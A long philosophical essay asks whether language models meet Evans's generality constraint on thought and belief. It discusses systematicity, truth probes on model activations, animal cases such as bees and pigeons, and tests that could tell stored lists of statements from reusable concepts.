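# The generality constraint as a condition on belief in language models

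## The generality constraint, belief and truth probes

The generality constraint, which the philosopher Gareth Evans set out in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), is the condition that anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G and that b is F. For example, anyone who can think that Sally is tall and that Mary is short can also think that Sally is short and that Mary is tall (Grzankowski 2022, *Generalized generality and non-propositional attitudes*). Evans used the condition to judge theories of human thought. Other philosophers, including Peter Carruthers and Elisabeth Camp, have since treated it as a criterion for whether a creature has conceptual thought at all (Clapp and Duhau, *Varieties of the generality constraint*).

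Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also raise that question. Researchers can often tell whether a statement a model has just processed is true by using a truth probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. The probe may not be detecting what the model believes, though. To believe something, a system must be able to think it, and if Evans was right, that requires being able to recombine the concepts in the thought. A system with this ability might produce a signal that separates true statements from false ones, but so might a much cruder system.

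### Evans's condition

Evans writes that a thinker who can think that a is F must have "the conceptual resources for entertaining the thought that a is G", for any property G the thinker can conceive of (quoted in Lievers, *The Structure of Thoughts*). Here a is a particular thing, and F and G are what one might think about it. This sentence varies only the predicate, but Clapp and Duhau point out that a footnote to the same passage also varies the subject. In the footnote, Evans places the thought that a is F "at the intersection of two series of thoughts". One series keeps the predicate and changes the subject ("Paris is in France", "Lyon is in France", "Rome is in France"), and the other keeps the subject and changes the predicate ("Paris is in France", "Paris is old", "Paris is north of Rome").

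The two series rest on Evans's view of what a thinker has to know. He held that someone who knows what it would be for "a is F" to be true uses two separate pieces of knowledge, one about the object and one about the property, and that each can be used without the other. He preferred to call a thought "a complex of the exercise of several distinct conceptual abilities" (quoted in Grzankowski) rather than say that it has parts in the way that a sentence has words. This matters for neural networks, which have no built-in symbols. The constraint requires that a thinker use the same ability whenever it thinks about Paris, and a network might have such an ability without having anything like an inner word for Paris.

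Many useful representations fail the generality constraint. The brain locates a sound partly by the difference between its arrival times at the two ears, and Evans observed that describing this computation means crediting the brain with representations of the speed of sound and the distance between the ears. Nobody infers that the same machinery could represent the speed of light, or the distance between two other things. Grzankowski cites another example, from Martin Davies, in which a creature has a detector for hawks diving on beetles but none for beetles diving on hawks. The detector carries information about hawks and beetles, and the creature may well act on it, but the hawk part of the state is not available for any other use.

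The short formula does not make fully clear how much recombination a thinker must manage. Evans conceded that the constraint may be an ideal to which human thought "only approximately conforms". A blow to the head, or the painfulness of a thought, can stop someone from forming it without showing that they lack the concepts. Evans also exempted combinations that make no sense, such as "Caesar is prime", though philosophers disagree about whether such thoughts should count. Clapp and Duhau treat the constraint as a template. Anyone who applies it has to specify what counts as an ability, what counts as entertaining a thought, and which recombinations the thinker must manage and how many. Normal adults would probably fail a version that is strict on all of these points, while a version that is loose on all of them would be close to trivial. *The generality of particular thought* (2010) rejects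 the strong version and defends a weaker one. A fair test of a language model should therefore use a version that people pass.

### Entertaining a thought and believing it

The constraint concerns which thoughts a subject can entertain, whether or not the subject accepts them. Someone who believes that Paris is in France need not believe that Rome is in France, but must be able to consider that idea and reject it. Suppose someone assents to the sentence "Paris is in France" and knows a good deal about Rome, but cannot understand the suggestion that Rome is in France. On Evans's view, this person does not grasp the thought that Paris is in France either, and has at most learned when to say yes to a sentence.

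Evans's generality constraint is a condition on having thoughts. It applies to belief indirectly, because to believe something is to accept a thought. Evidence about false, odd and never-asserted statements therefore counts as much as evidence about familiar true ones. Philosophers dispute whether belief requires meeting the constraint, and some would credit animals with beliefs whose parts recombine only in some cases.

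It is an open question what entertaining a thought involves. Clapp and Duhau list several candidates, including grasping the conditions under which the thought would be true, being able to verify or falsify it, and merely recognising that it is the sort of thing that could be true. A language model will compute something in response to any input, whether "Paris is in France", "Rome is in France" or a random string of words. If that were enough for entertaining a thought, every language model would satisfy the constraint, even before training. A serious reading has to require that the model's processing of "Rome is in France" draw on whatever it uses for Rome in other statements about Rome, and on whatever it uses for being in France in other statements about France.

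### Systematicity

Cognitive science has a condition similar to Evans's. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two accounts of how minds work. On the classical account, a mind operates on symbols that combine according to rules, a "language of thought". On the connectionist account, a mind is a network of simple units with weighted connections, and today's language models descend from this kind of system. Both accounts posit inner states that represent the world, but only the classical account says those states have the combinatorial structure of a language.

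Their best-known argument starts from systematicity: the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think others built from the same parts. Fodor had described the linguistic version a year earlier, writing that the ability to produce or understand some sentences is "intrinsically connected to the ability to produce/understand many of the others". A mind that can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary, but it cannot think that Peter loves Mary if it has no way of thinking about Peter. Evans's formula has the same limit, since it covers only properties the subject already has a conception of.

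Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, explain the argument with a toy language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. The simplest way to store the language is as a list. But if every mind that speaks it has all four sentences, a list doesn't explain why, because a list with one sentence missing would be just as good. If we analyse the sentences into two names and a relation, the completeness is no longer a coincidence. Goodale and Mascarenhas call a mind that has aRb but lacks bRa "punctate". Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that no such minds exist and that a theory of the mind should explain why. A symbolic system explains this by default, since blocking a permutation takes extra rules, whereas a network does not, even if training happens to leave it with all four sentences.

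Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically by implementing a classical system. The dispute was about what would explain that behaviour. Likewise, a language model that handles new combinations of words well has passed a behavioural test, but passing doesn't show what explains its success.

Systematicity and the generality constraint are similar, but as Clapp and Duhau put it, Fodor took systematicity to be an empirical fact that needs explaining, while Evans imposed generality a priori, as a restriction on what counts as thought. Suppose a language model dealt competently with "Mary loves John" but failed on "John loves Mary". Fodor and Pylyshyn would have evidence that the model is built differently from a human mind. Evans would have grounds for saying that the model never had the thought that Mary loves John, whatever text it produced, and so never believed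 it.

### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

A concept, as the term is used here, is a reusable part of a thought that makes the same contribution to every thought it occurs in. A proposition is what a statement says, and it can be true or false. Differently worded statements can express the same proposition, as when one speaker says in French what another has said in English. A propositional attitude is a state directed at a proposition. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives belief and desire as the standard examples. He adds supposition, which is assuming something for the sake of argument, and credence, which is belief that comes in degrees. For example, a person whose credence in rain today is 0.25 thinks there is a one-in-four chance of rain.

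On one standard view, propositions are structures of concepts. On a rival view, a proposition is only the set of possible worlds, or ways things could be, in which it is true, and such a set contains no concept of Paris, for example. Evans's question still arises on the rival view, because the structure may lie in the inner state that represents the proposition or, as Grzankowski prefers, in the thinker's abilities. One can test a language model for this structure either way, because a test requires only that thinking the proposition draws on reusable concepts.

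Chalmers stresses that finding active concepts in a system falls well short of showing what attitude the system has. If a researcher finds that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if the researcher establishes which proposition the system represents, its attitude to that proposition is still unsettled. A system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened, suppose so for the sake of argument, or have an earthquake as a goal.

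Attitudes can also be dispositional or occurrent. A sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional, while a judgement that someone is making right now is occurrent. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, occurrent attitudes would be in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights. He also proposes a looser category of "generalized propositional attitudes", which do not require a mind. Even a thermostat might qualify, since it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. A thermostat recombines almost nothing, so granting a language model attitudes in this looser sense does not settle whether it meets Evans's generality constraint.

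### Activations, probes and interventions

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) outlines how they work. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. At every layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's vector with information from other tokens. In a sentence about a class, for example, the vector for "it" comes to reflect that "it" refers to the class. The model uses the final vectors to compute a probability for each possible next token. The numbers computed at each layer are called activations, and they change with every input. The weights, which are set during training, determine how one layer's activations produce the next layer's.

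To build a truth probe, a researcher collects statements already known to be true or false, runs each through the model, and records the activation vector h at a chosen layer, often for the last token. For a linear probe, the researcher then looks for a vector w and a number c such that w·h + c is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. (The product w·h is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of w and h.) The researcher then tests the probe on statements not used in the fitting. If it still sorts them well, w marks a truth direction, a line through the space of possible activations along which true and false statements separate. The score w·h + c depends only on the position of h along that line.

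Success of this kind is correlational. As Millière and Buckner explain, it shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it. To find out, researchers change the activations or the weights and see what else changes. Millière and Buckner give an example from grammar. A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" seems to track that "keys" is plural, and a probe can test whether its activations carry that information. When Lasri and colleagues (2022) erased information about number from a model's activations, the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects, which is good evidence that it had been using the information. Researchers can test for truth in the same way, by adding a multiple of w to h or subtracting the part of h that lies along w, and then checking whether the model's answers shift.

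Many philosophers call an inner state a representation only if it carries information and the system uses that information. Many add that the state must be capable of being wrong, which requires some account of what the state is for. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose standards specifically for belief. On Millière and Buckner's summary, the state should track the truth, it should be logically and semantically consistent, the same decoding method should work across domains, and the model should use the state to guide its output. Existing probes have trouble meeting these demanding standards, notably with negated statements. None of the four standards mentions recombination. Consistency and uniformity indirectly favor reusable concepts, since it is hard to see how a model could stay consistent over a wide range of statements without them,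 but information and use hardly do, as the hawk-and-beetle detector shows.

A truth direction could arise in at least two ways. With concept-level structure, a model has one internal state for Paris that plays the same role in every statement about Paris, another for being in France, and a truth signal that depends on how the two fit together. With a statement-level regularity, the signal follows some property of whole statements that tends to accompany truth, such as resemblance to the plain affirmative sentences of an encyclopaedia. A model could use this regularity to answer questions without any state for Paris that it used elsewhere. Either arrangement can give a probe high accuracy on new statements of a familiar type, and under either, pushing the activations along w might turn a "yes" into a "no". Neither result would therefore show whether the signal is an attitude to a proposition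 made of concepts or a regularity among statements.

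## Whether belief requires recombinable concepts

What belief requires determines how much it matters whether a truth signal rests on concepts or on a statement-level regularity. Evans, Christopher Peacocke and Martin Davies gave different arguments that belief requires concepts that can be recombined. Some of their critics accept that belief involves concepts but deny that the concepts must recombine freely. Others deny that a belief needs to have parts at all.

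### Arguments for the requirement

Evans's argument in *The Varieties of Reference* starts from what it takes to have a thought. Extended from thought to belief, it runs:

1. To think that a is F, a thinker must know what it would be for a to be F.
2. This knowledge has two components: knowing what it would be for something to be a, and knowing what it would be for something to be F.
3. Someone who knows what it would be for something to be a, and also knows what it would be for something to be G, therefore has everything needed to think that a is G.
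4. To believe that a is F is to accept the thought that a is F, so anyone who believes it can also think that a is G.

The dispute is mostly about whether the knowledge has two components. The creature that detects hawks diving on beetles responds to a whole situation and has no separate grasp of hawks. Evans could reply that the creature merely responds, and does not know what it would be for a hawk to dive on a beetle. But this reply makes separability part of what "know" means, and a critic who thinks the creature's grasp of the situation is enough has no reason to accept it. Evans's argument explains a demanding conception of thought better than it shows that every believer has such thoughts.

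Even people may fail the generality constraint. Clapp and Duhau compare "Obama passed the health care bill" with "The health care bill passed Obama". English speakers know fairly well what would make the first sentence true. The second is also grammatical, but out of context they have no idea what would make it true. Charles Travis argued in 1994 that if thinking requires a grasp of truth conditions, people fail the constraint for many of their thoughts. The constraint could be limited to exclude such combinations as category mistakes, but this requires a way to identify category mistakes that does more than list the combinations people find unthinkable.

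In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Peacocke derived the constraint from a theory that individuates each concept by what a thinker must do to possess it. For example, someone possesses the concept *and* only if they find it compelling to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer either one from "A and B". Peacocke held that these conditions also help determine what a concept refers to, so possessing a concept of an object involves knowing what makes something that object, and possessing a concept of a property involves knowing what makes something have it. A thinker with both concepts can consider whether the object has the property. Peacocke limited the claim to objects of which the predicate is either true or false, which excludes "Caesar is prime" if that sentence is neither.

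This derivation gives the constraint a firmer basis than Evans did, but it starts from contents made up of concepts. A philosopher who takes the content of a belief to be a set of possible worlds could agree with Peacocke about concepts and still ask why belief should involve them.

The third argument begins with states that carry information without being beliefs. When someone sees how far away a cup is, their visual system has registered small differences between the images in the two eyes. This state helps to cause a belief about the cup, but the person has no belief about the differences. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), Stephen Stich called such states subdoxastic, meaning "below belief". He said that people cannot normally report them and that they are cut off from general inference. Suppose that a speaker's mind contains a certain rule of English grammar, and that the speaker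 believes that if English has this rule, then Chomsky is mistaken. Someone who also believed that English has the rule would conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. The speaker does not draw this conclusion, because the state containing the rule affects only which sentences sound right.

Evans gave a similar example in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981). A rat that became ill after eating a certain food will avoid it. A person who believes that the food is poisonous can also avoid it, but might instead keep it from a child or serve it to an enemy. The person's belief has indefinitely many uses, depending on what else the person believes and wants, while the rat's state has only one. Davies, in *Tacit Knowledge and Subdoxastic States* (1989), used the generality constraint to distinguish the two kinds of state. A believer must have the concepts that make up what they believe, whereas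 a speaker can follow a rule about noun phrases without having the concept of a noun phrase.

People use the same belief in many different inferences, which is a reason to expect beliefs to involve reusable concepts. From "this mushroom is a death cap" and "death caps are poisonous", a person infers "this mushroom is poisonous", and the inference seems to work because both premises involve the same concept of a death cap. A state without reusable parts would need a separate link to every belief it could combine with. People constantly combine beliefs for the first time, so it is hard to see how all the links could already be in place.

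This argument is more persuasive than the other two because it starts from something that beliefs evidently do. However, the recombination requirement it supports comes in degrees. People can hold two beliefs for years without drawing the obvious conclusion from them, so beliefs, like subdoxastic states, are not fully available to inference, and the two may differ only in how widely they combine.

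Stich was writing about people, but his distinction applies naturally to language models. Suppose that changing a truth direction altered a model's answers to direct questions about whether a statement is true, but nothing else the model did with the statement. The direction would then resemble the state behind the speaker's sense of grammar. It would carry information and have effects, but it would not be a belief by Stich's standard.

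### Nonsense, bees and pigeons

Evans exempted combinations that make no sense, and Camp argued in 2004 that he should not have. On her view, "Caesar is prime" is absurd but still thinkable. Someone who accepted it could infer that at least one Roman general is prime, and people often find metaphorical uses for such sentences. If Camp is right, defenders of the constraint no longer need a theory of category mistakes. But the constraint also becomes stronger, because a thinker must then be able to entertain every grammatical combination of their concepts.

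In her later paper, *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), Camp requires a conceptual thinker to do more than recombine its representations. As Clapp and Duhau describe her proposal, being able to think a thought means being able to think it independently of any particular stimulus. An animal whose representations recombine extensively would not meet this requirement if it used each representation only when something in its surroundings triggered it. The requirement makes sense because the ability to represent food in a new place is much more useful to a creature that plans than to one that never thinks about absent food.

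Carruthers raised the case of animals whose concepts recombine only in part. Outside the hive, a bee navigates by the sun and can represent that there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive. Inside the dark hive, it relies on gravity and smell and can represent that the brood chamber is above it. Carruthers suggests that a bee may be unable to combine these two kinds of spatial representation, so that it could never think that there is nectar 200 metres north of the brood chamber. He rejected what he called the Strong Generality Constraint, which requires a creature's concepts to combine with all the others it could have, rather than conclude that bees lack concepts. He replaced it with a weak version, which requires them to combine only with some.

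Clapp and Duhau argue that the bee does not fail even the strong version of the constraint. The constraint covers only combinations that are grammatical in the thinker's own system of representation. If bees use one system outside the hive and another inside it, a mixture of the two is grammatical in neither, so a bee that can't produce the mixture doesn't violate the constraint. This reply fits the wording of Carruthers's principle, but it makes the constraint too easy to satisfy. Any creature could satisfy it if we divided its mind into enough separate systems, and the beetle's enemy would satisfy it with a system containing a single representation.

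Weiskopf (2010), by contrast, argued in *Concepts and the Modularity of Thought* that concepts should recombine freely regardless of subject matter, and that this rules out "massively modular" minds, which consist largely of special-purpose systems. Carruthers has defended a massively modular account of the human mind, so on his view the strong constraint would cast doubt on whether humans, as well as bees, have concepts.

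Jacob Beck's *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought* (2012) gives a case in which representations fail to recombine even within a single system. Many animals, and people who have no time to count, represent quantities approximately. How well they can tell two quantities apart depends on the ratio between them. Suppose that a pigeon can tell that one number of pecks is smaller than another only if it is at most nine tenths as large. The pigeon could then represent that 40 pecks are fewer than 50 and that 47 pecks are fewer than 60. It could not represent that 47 pecks are fewer than 50, although it can represent each number and the relation.

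On Beck's account, the pigeon can't form the missing thought because of the way it represents quantity, and better attention or memory would not help. A defender of the constraint might compare the pigeon to a person who can't form a thought because of a blow to the head, but the comparison is weak for this reason. Beck concluded that the pigeon's states play a part in cognition but lack conceptual content. One could also conclude that they are beliefs and that belief doesn't require full generality. The choice depends partly on how one uses the word "belief". Either way, a creature can compare quantities and act sensibly on the result even though some of its representations don't recombine.

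Bees and pigeons therefore cast doubt on Evans's official version of the constraint as a condition on belief, unless one denies that such animals have beliefs. They give much less support to the idea that a belief could have no reusable parts, because both animals can recombine parts of their representations a good deal, within limits. Carruthers's bee can represent nectar at many distances and in many directions, and Beck's pigeon can compare 50 pecks with 40, 30 or 70.

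### Weak and strong versions

Clapp and Duhau propose a template with settings for ability, entertainment and substitution (exchanging one part of a thought for another). Travis objected to strict settings for entertainment, and Carruthers to strict settings for substitution. Camp's requirement of independence from stimuli is a strict setting for ability.

Few philosophers who write about language models apply Evans's constraint by name. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) examines language models using several theories of representation and belief, but it doesn't cite Evans and discusses compositional structure mainly in a footnote. Millière and Buckner approach the issue through systematicity. The demands on a language model in the table below are therefore inferences from the wording of each version, not claims made by the philosophers listed.

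| Version | What a thinker must be able to do | What it would demand of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical rearrangement (Fodor and Pylyshyn, as Clapp and Duhau read them) | Recognise every grammatical rearrangement of a sentence's own words as grammatical | Treat "Mary loves John" as well formed if it treats "John loves Mary" as well formed |
| Some recombination (Carruthers) | Use each concept in at least some other thoughts | Use its state for Paris in at least some other statements about Paris |
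| Recombination without a trigger (Camp 2009) | Think the recombined thoughts when nothing present calls for them | Draw on the fact that Paris is in France when no part of the prompt states it or asks about it |
| Wide recombination | Understand most combinations that make sense, with occasional lapses | Process most sensible new combinations using the states it already has for their parts |
| Full recombination within categories (Evans) | Know what it would be for every combination that makes sense to be true | Do the same for every sensible combination, with no gaps between subjects |
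| Full recombination across categories (Camp 2004) | Understand every grammatical combination, including "Caesar is prime" | Draw correct conclusions from absurd statements as well as sensible ones |

The order is only approximate because the versions differ in more than one way. A creature that could recombine concepts widely, but only in response to stimuli, would pass Evans's version but fail Camp's requirement of independence.

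Language models almost certainly meet the grammatical version of the constraint. In work that Millière and Buckner describe, models trained only on sentences with the subject next to the verb still made verbs agree with their subjects when many words separated them. But recognising a sentence as grammatical requires no view about what would make it true, so meeting this version is weak evidence of belief.

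The version that requires only some recombination is also weak. A model would meet it if it used one state for Paris in statements about geography and nowhere else. Such a model would be more than a list of sentences, but it would be in much the same position as the bee. Evans's full-strength version, however, would exclude many human thoughts, and the version without categories is even stronger.

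The argument from subdoxastic states suggests that belief requires wide recombination, because this lets a belief serve unanticipated purposes. Requiring "most combinations that make sense" is vague, and no one has found a principled threshold. The pattern of failures is probably more informative than their number. People's lapses are scattered, whereas the bee fails whenever a thought would combine representations from both of its systems. If a model used a concept competently throughout one subject or format but never outside it, its failures would resemble the bee's, even if it scored well overall.

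Camp's condition that thought be independent of stimuli is harder to apply to a language model, because everything a model computes is a response to some input. Read literally, the condition might exclude every model that runs only when prompted. But Camp was concerned with thoughts that only one kind of stimulus can set off. A model asked which currency a traveller will need at the Louvre has to use the fact that Paris is in France, although the question mentions neither. A model that used the fact in this and many other cases, rather than only in reply to "Where is Paris?", would come close to what Camp had in mind.

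*Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) cites a comparable scale used in machine learning, proposed by Robert Hadley in 1994, which grades systematicity by how freely terms recombine. A weakly systematic network can handle new sentences as long as each word appears in a position it occupied during training, while a strongly systematic one can also handle words in new positions. A network trained on sentences with "Mary" only as a subject would need strong systematicity to handle "John loves Mary". Hadley's scale concerns substitution in the sense of Clapp and Duhau. A network could score well on it without knowing what would make any of the sentences true.

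### Belief without parts

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis took the content of a belief to be a set of possible worlds, which lets them explain inference without appealing to parts that the beliefs share. On their account, a person believes a proposition if it is true in every world the person has not ruled out. Suppose someone believes that this mushroom is a death cap and that death caps are poisonous. Both propositions are true in every world the person has not ruled out, so the mushroom is poisonous in all of those worlds, and the person therefore believes that it is poisonous.

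This weakens the argument from inference to concepts, but the simple version of the account implies that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs, which is plainly false. Since mathematical truths hold in all possible worlds, anyone who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 would also believe every other mathematical truth. Stalnaker replied that one person can have several separate belief states and may fail to combine them. He also treated many mathematical discoveries as discoveries about which proposition a sentence expresses. Both replies are reasonable, but separate belief states bring back some of the structure the account removed, because something has to determine which beliefs belong together.

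If contents have no parts, something else must make a state a belief with a particular content. In *Inquiry* (1984), Stalnaker explains belief through action. Goldstein and Levinstein quote his view that to believe P is to be "disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires" in a world where P and one's other beliefs are true. Desires have a matching definition in terms of beliefs, so an interpreter must work out both together. Lewis posed the general task in 1974 with an imaginary subject, Karl. As Chalmers recounts it, the interpreter knows every physical fact about Karl and must work out what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Donald Davidson's interpreter had only facts about behaviour. Lewis's interpreter may also look inside Karl, but need not find each belief there as a separate item.

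Maps illustrate how this could be. The philosopher Frank Ramsey compared beliefs to a map by which we steer, and Lewis took up the comparison. A map of France indicates that Paris is north of Lyon, that Paris is west of Strasbourg, and much else, but no part of the map represents just one of these facts. Moving the dot for Paris changes many of them at once. Chalmers gives the example of a mouse with a map-like representation of places, and suggests that the mouse endorses a spatial structure even though it has no belief with the form of a sentence. Grzankowski similarly thinks that a picture can have a proposition as its content, and that it differs from a sentence in its vehicle, the thing that carries the content.

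Maps have reusable parts. The dot for Paris contributes to every fact the map shows about Paris, and anyone who can draw a map with Paris north of Lyon can draw one with Lyon north of Paris. A creature with map-like beliefs would therefore satisfy much of the constraint for spatial thoughts. It would have trouble with thoughts that ordinary maps cannot express, such as that the capital is either Paris or Lyon, or that some town has no church. Map-like belief is therefore better evidence that beliefs need not be structured like sentences than that they need not have recombinable parts.

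Dispositional and interpretationist accounts place even fewer conditions on inner states. Goldstein and Levinstein describe dispositionalism as the view that an agent believes P if it is disposed to behave as if P. Interpretationists such as Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough to be best explained by them. A language model's only basic action may be to produce text, but Goldstein and Levinstein think a person who could act only through text could still have beliefs. They also point to coding agents, which divide a task into smaller goals, write and test programs, and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes a file contains an error and wants to correct it.

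The main difficulty on these accounts is that a small change in a prompt can greatly change what a language model does, so it may be hard to find one set of beliefs and goals that explains its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein consider two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, might explain the variation. They regard the question as open. An interpretationist would treat a model's failure to recombine concepts as a defect in its behaviour, to be weighed along with inconsistent answers and abandoned plans, rather than as a sign that it lacked a necessary part of belief.

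Chalmers's generalized propositional attitudes go further in the same direction. He broadens the attitudes, so that a system's states might play roles unlike those of human belief and desire, and he broadens their objects, so that an attitude can have a spatial layout or a set of possible worlds as its content. His reasons are practical. Researchers want to know what an AI system takes to be the case and what it aims at, and they can investigate this without first settling whether the system has a mind. He expects such systems to obey some version of the principle that an agent acts in ways it believes will bring about what it desires, because he thinks this principle is plausibly part of what belief and desire are.

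Chalmers also thinks there are several notions of belief and that disputes over which one is real belief are at least partly verbal. This is a sensible response to some of the argument over bees and pigeons, but it leaves the question about recombination open. If a language model's state about Paris were as isolated as a thermostat's state about the temperature, it might still count as a generalized attitude, but we couldn't safely use it to predict how the model would respond to a new question about Paris.

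### Abilities and the form of inner states

Someone who thinks that beliefs need no parts can still accept the generality constraint, because Evans described what a thinker must be able to think, and different inner arrangements can provide the same abilities. Clapp and Duhau illustrate this with two codes that can each identify all four squares of a two-by-two grid. One code uses pairs of numbers in a fixed order, so <1,2> and <2,1> refer to different squares. The other uses a letter for the column and a number for the row, in either order, so (a,2) and (2,a) refer to the same square.

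An interpretationist can explain why the constraint should hold. An interpreter has grounds to credit someone with the belief that Paris is in France only if the person's behaviour distinguishes that possibility from others, such as Paris being in Spain or Rome being in France. The evidence for one belief is therefore also evidence that the person can consider related thoughts. On this account, generality follows from how interpreters attribute beliefs, and it would hold even if the person's brain contained nothing resembling a sentence.

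Fodor rejected this separation between abilities and inner form because he argued that structured representations best explain the systematicity of thought. Clapp and Duhau reply that "systematic" changes its meaning during that argument. The conclusion is about how parts determine truth conditions, so the premise must be that people grasp the truth conditions of the recombined thoughts, and the reversed sentence about Obama suggests that they often don't. The premise is more plausible if it concerns only the ability to recognise grammatical sentences, but then it doesn't support the conclusion about truth conditions.

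Clapp and Duhau find a related problem in Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument against connectionism. Linguists can describe English independently of any particular person, so it is an interesting fact about a person that they recognise all the grammatical rearrangements of an English sentence. But no one can describe the grammar of a person's inner code independently of what the person can do with it. Clapp and Duhau imagine a creature whose inner code works like a phrase book, a list of sentences without parts. These sentences have no rearrangements, so the creature trivially recognises every rearrangement, and its thought counts as systematic although it has no structure.

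The same difficulty would arise for a language model. A researcher can use English grammar to specify in advance which recombinations a model should handle, so a behavioural test need not be trivial. There is no comparable grammar for the model's activations, and a researcher who decides afterwards what counts as a well-formed inner state can make almost any model pass. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025), a survey of how machine-learning researchers test for systematicity, distinguishes the two kinds in its title.

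Inner states are also relevant to belief, because it matters how a system comes to have its abilities. Ned Block imagined a machine, known as Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each remark in a database of all possible exchanges. Its replies would display every recombination that a tester could ask for. If behaviour alone were sufficient for belief, Blockhead would have beliefs, and many philosophers regard that as a reason to reject purely behavioural accounts. Real language models differ from Blockhead because, as Millière and Buckner note, they produce text that their training data did not contain, and their capacity for memorisation is limited.

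In work on connectionism from around 1990, William Ramsey, Stich and Joseph Garon argued for a much stronger condition on inner states. In ordinary explanations, one belief can cause an action while another belief that would have led to the same action plays no part. They concluded that beliefs must be separate enough to have effects individually, and that networks spreading all their information across the same weights contain no such states. Chalmers mentions their argument but holds that a connectionist system can have propositional attitudes without being organised around them and without a language of thought. A system could have beliefs in his sense even if researchers found no component that corresponded to a single belief.

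Evans's requirement that a thinker use the same ability in every thought about Paris excludes Blockhead, whose entries for different statements about Paris have no common explanation. It does not require a language of thought, however, because the ability could depend on a map, a pattern of activity or a symbol. Grzankowski agrees that thoughts must have a structure that accounts for their generality, but he finds the standard account in terms of sentence-like representations too narrow. Davies turned the idea of a common explanation into a condition on causes, which he called causal systematicity.

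## How to tell a list of statements from a structure of concepts

A single state that causes a whole family of thoughts is hard to detect from outside, because two speakers can agree about every sentence of a language and still follow different rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* quotes an example from Quine in which Danish schoolboys learn English at two schools, one using an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin and the other a streamlined one. Both grammars allow exactly the same sentences, so the boys all sound alike, but each grammar guides only half of them. A visitor could tell the boys apart by asking which book they used, but that question has no answer for someone who picked up the language at home, or for a language model. In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge*, Evans described other evidence that could distinguish such speakers.

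### A language of one hundred sentences

Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence joins a name to a predicate, as in "John is bald" or "Harry is happy", so the language has one hundred sentences. A theory of meaning for it must state what would make each sentence true. The simplest theory is a list of one hundred separate clauses. A structured theory has ten clauses for the names, ten for the predicates and a rule for combining them, and gives the same results. The four-sentence language of Goodale and Mascarenhas poses the same problem, but the evidence is easier to see in a larger language.

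Evans proposed that a speaker who tacitly knows a theory of meaning has one disposition for each expression that has its own clause in the theory. A speaker who knows the list has one hundred dispositions, one for each sentence. A speaker who knows the structured theory has about twenty and uses them in pairs. The disposition for "John" works with any predicate the speaker understands, and leads the speaker to take the sentence to mean that John has the property the predicate expresses. For Evans, a disposition involved a state of the speaker that explains the regularity in behaviour, so the two speakers differ even if they understand the same sentences.

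The two speakers differ in how they learn a new name, such as "Mary", when it is added to the language's existing ten. The speaker with the list has to learn ten new entries, and knowing nine of them doesn't help with the tenth. The speaker with the structured theory may work out who Mary is from one or two of the new sentences, and then understands all ten.

The sentences a speaker loses after an injury are also evidence of whether the speaker has a list or a structure. If an injury destroys the state behind "John", the structured speaker loses the ten sentences about John and keeps the other ninety. A speaker with a list could lose the same ten, but if the injury removed ten of the hundred entries at random, the chance of losing all the sentences with one name, or all the sentences with one predicate, would be about one in 870 billion.

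Finally, the speakers may have to revise what they know, for example if "John" comes to name a different man. The structured speaker makes one change, and ten thoughts change together, while the other speaker has to correct ten entries one at a time and might overlook three. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), which reviews the debate that followed Evans's paper, credits the evidence from learning and loss to Evans and the evidence from revision to Davies.

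### Why loss is not enough

Davies turned to revision because he saw that the pattern of sentences a speaker loses can be misleading. He imagined a speaker who has the list, with each of its hundred entries stored in its own cell of a ten-by-ten memory. Two kinds of nutrient keep the cells alive, and a cell that stops receiving them loses its entry. If the supply fails along the row for "John", this speaker loses exactly the sentences that the structured speaker would lose, but still has only a list. The supply lines have nothing to do with what the entries mean, and would work the same way if the cells held a hundred recipes.

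A researcher could make this mistake with a language model. If switching off one component makes the model fail on every statement about Paris, that component might be the model's concept of Paris, or it might only keep certain stored facts available, as the nutrient does. Revision is better evidence of a concept because the nutrient supply cannot rewrite ten entries when "John" starts to refer to someone else.

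Even so, *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* asks why there could not be a similar counterexample for revision. One is easy to construct by adding a search routine that, whenever "John" changes its meaning, finds and rewrites every entry containing the name. The ten entries now change together, although each still has its own cell. Davies could reply that the search routine treats "John" as a reusable unit, so the whole system is more than a list. This is true, but when the speaker hears "John is bald", the routine is idle and only one entry is used. An experimenter who altered that entry directly would find the other nine unchanged. Evidence from revision therefore depends on where the change is made. Retraining a model on a new fact about Paris might set off something like the search routine, whereas changing the state the model uses while it processes a statement would bypass it.

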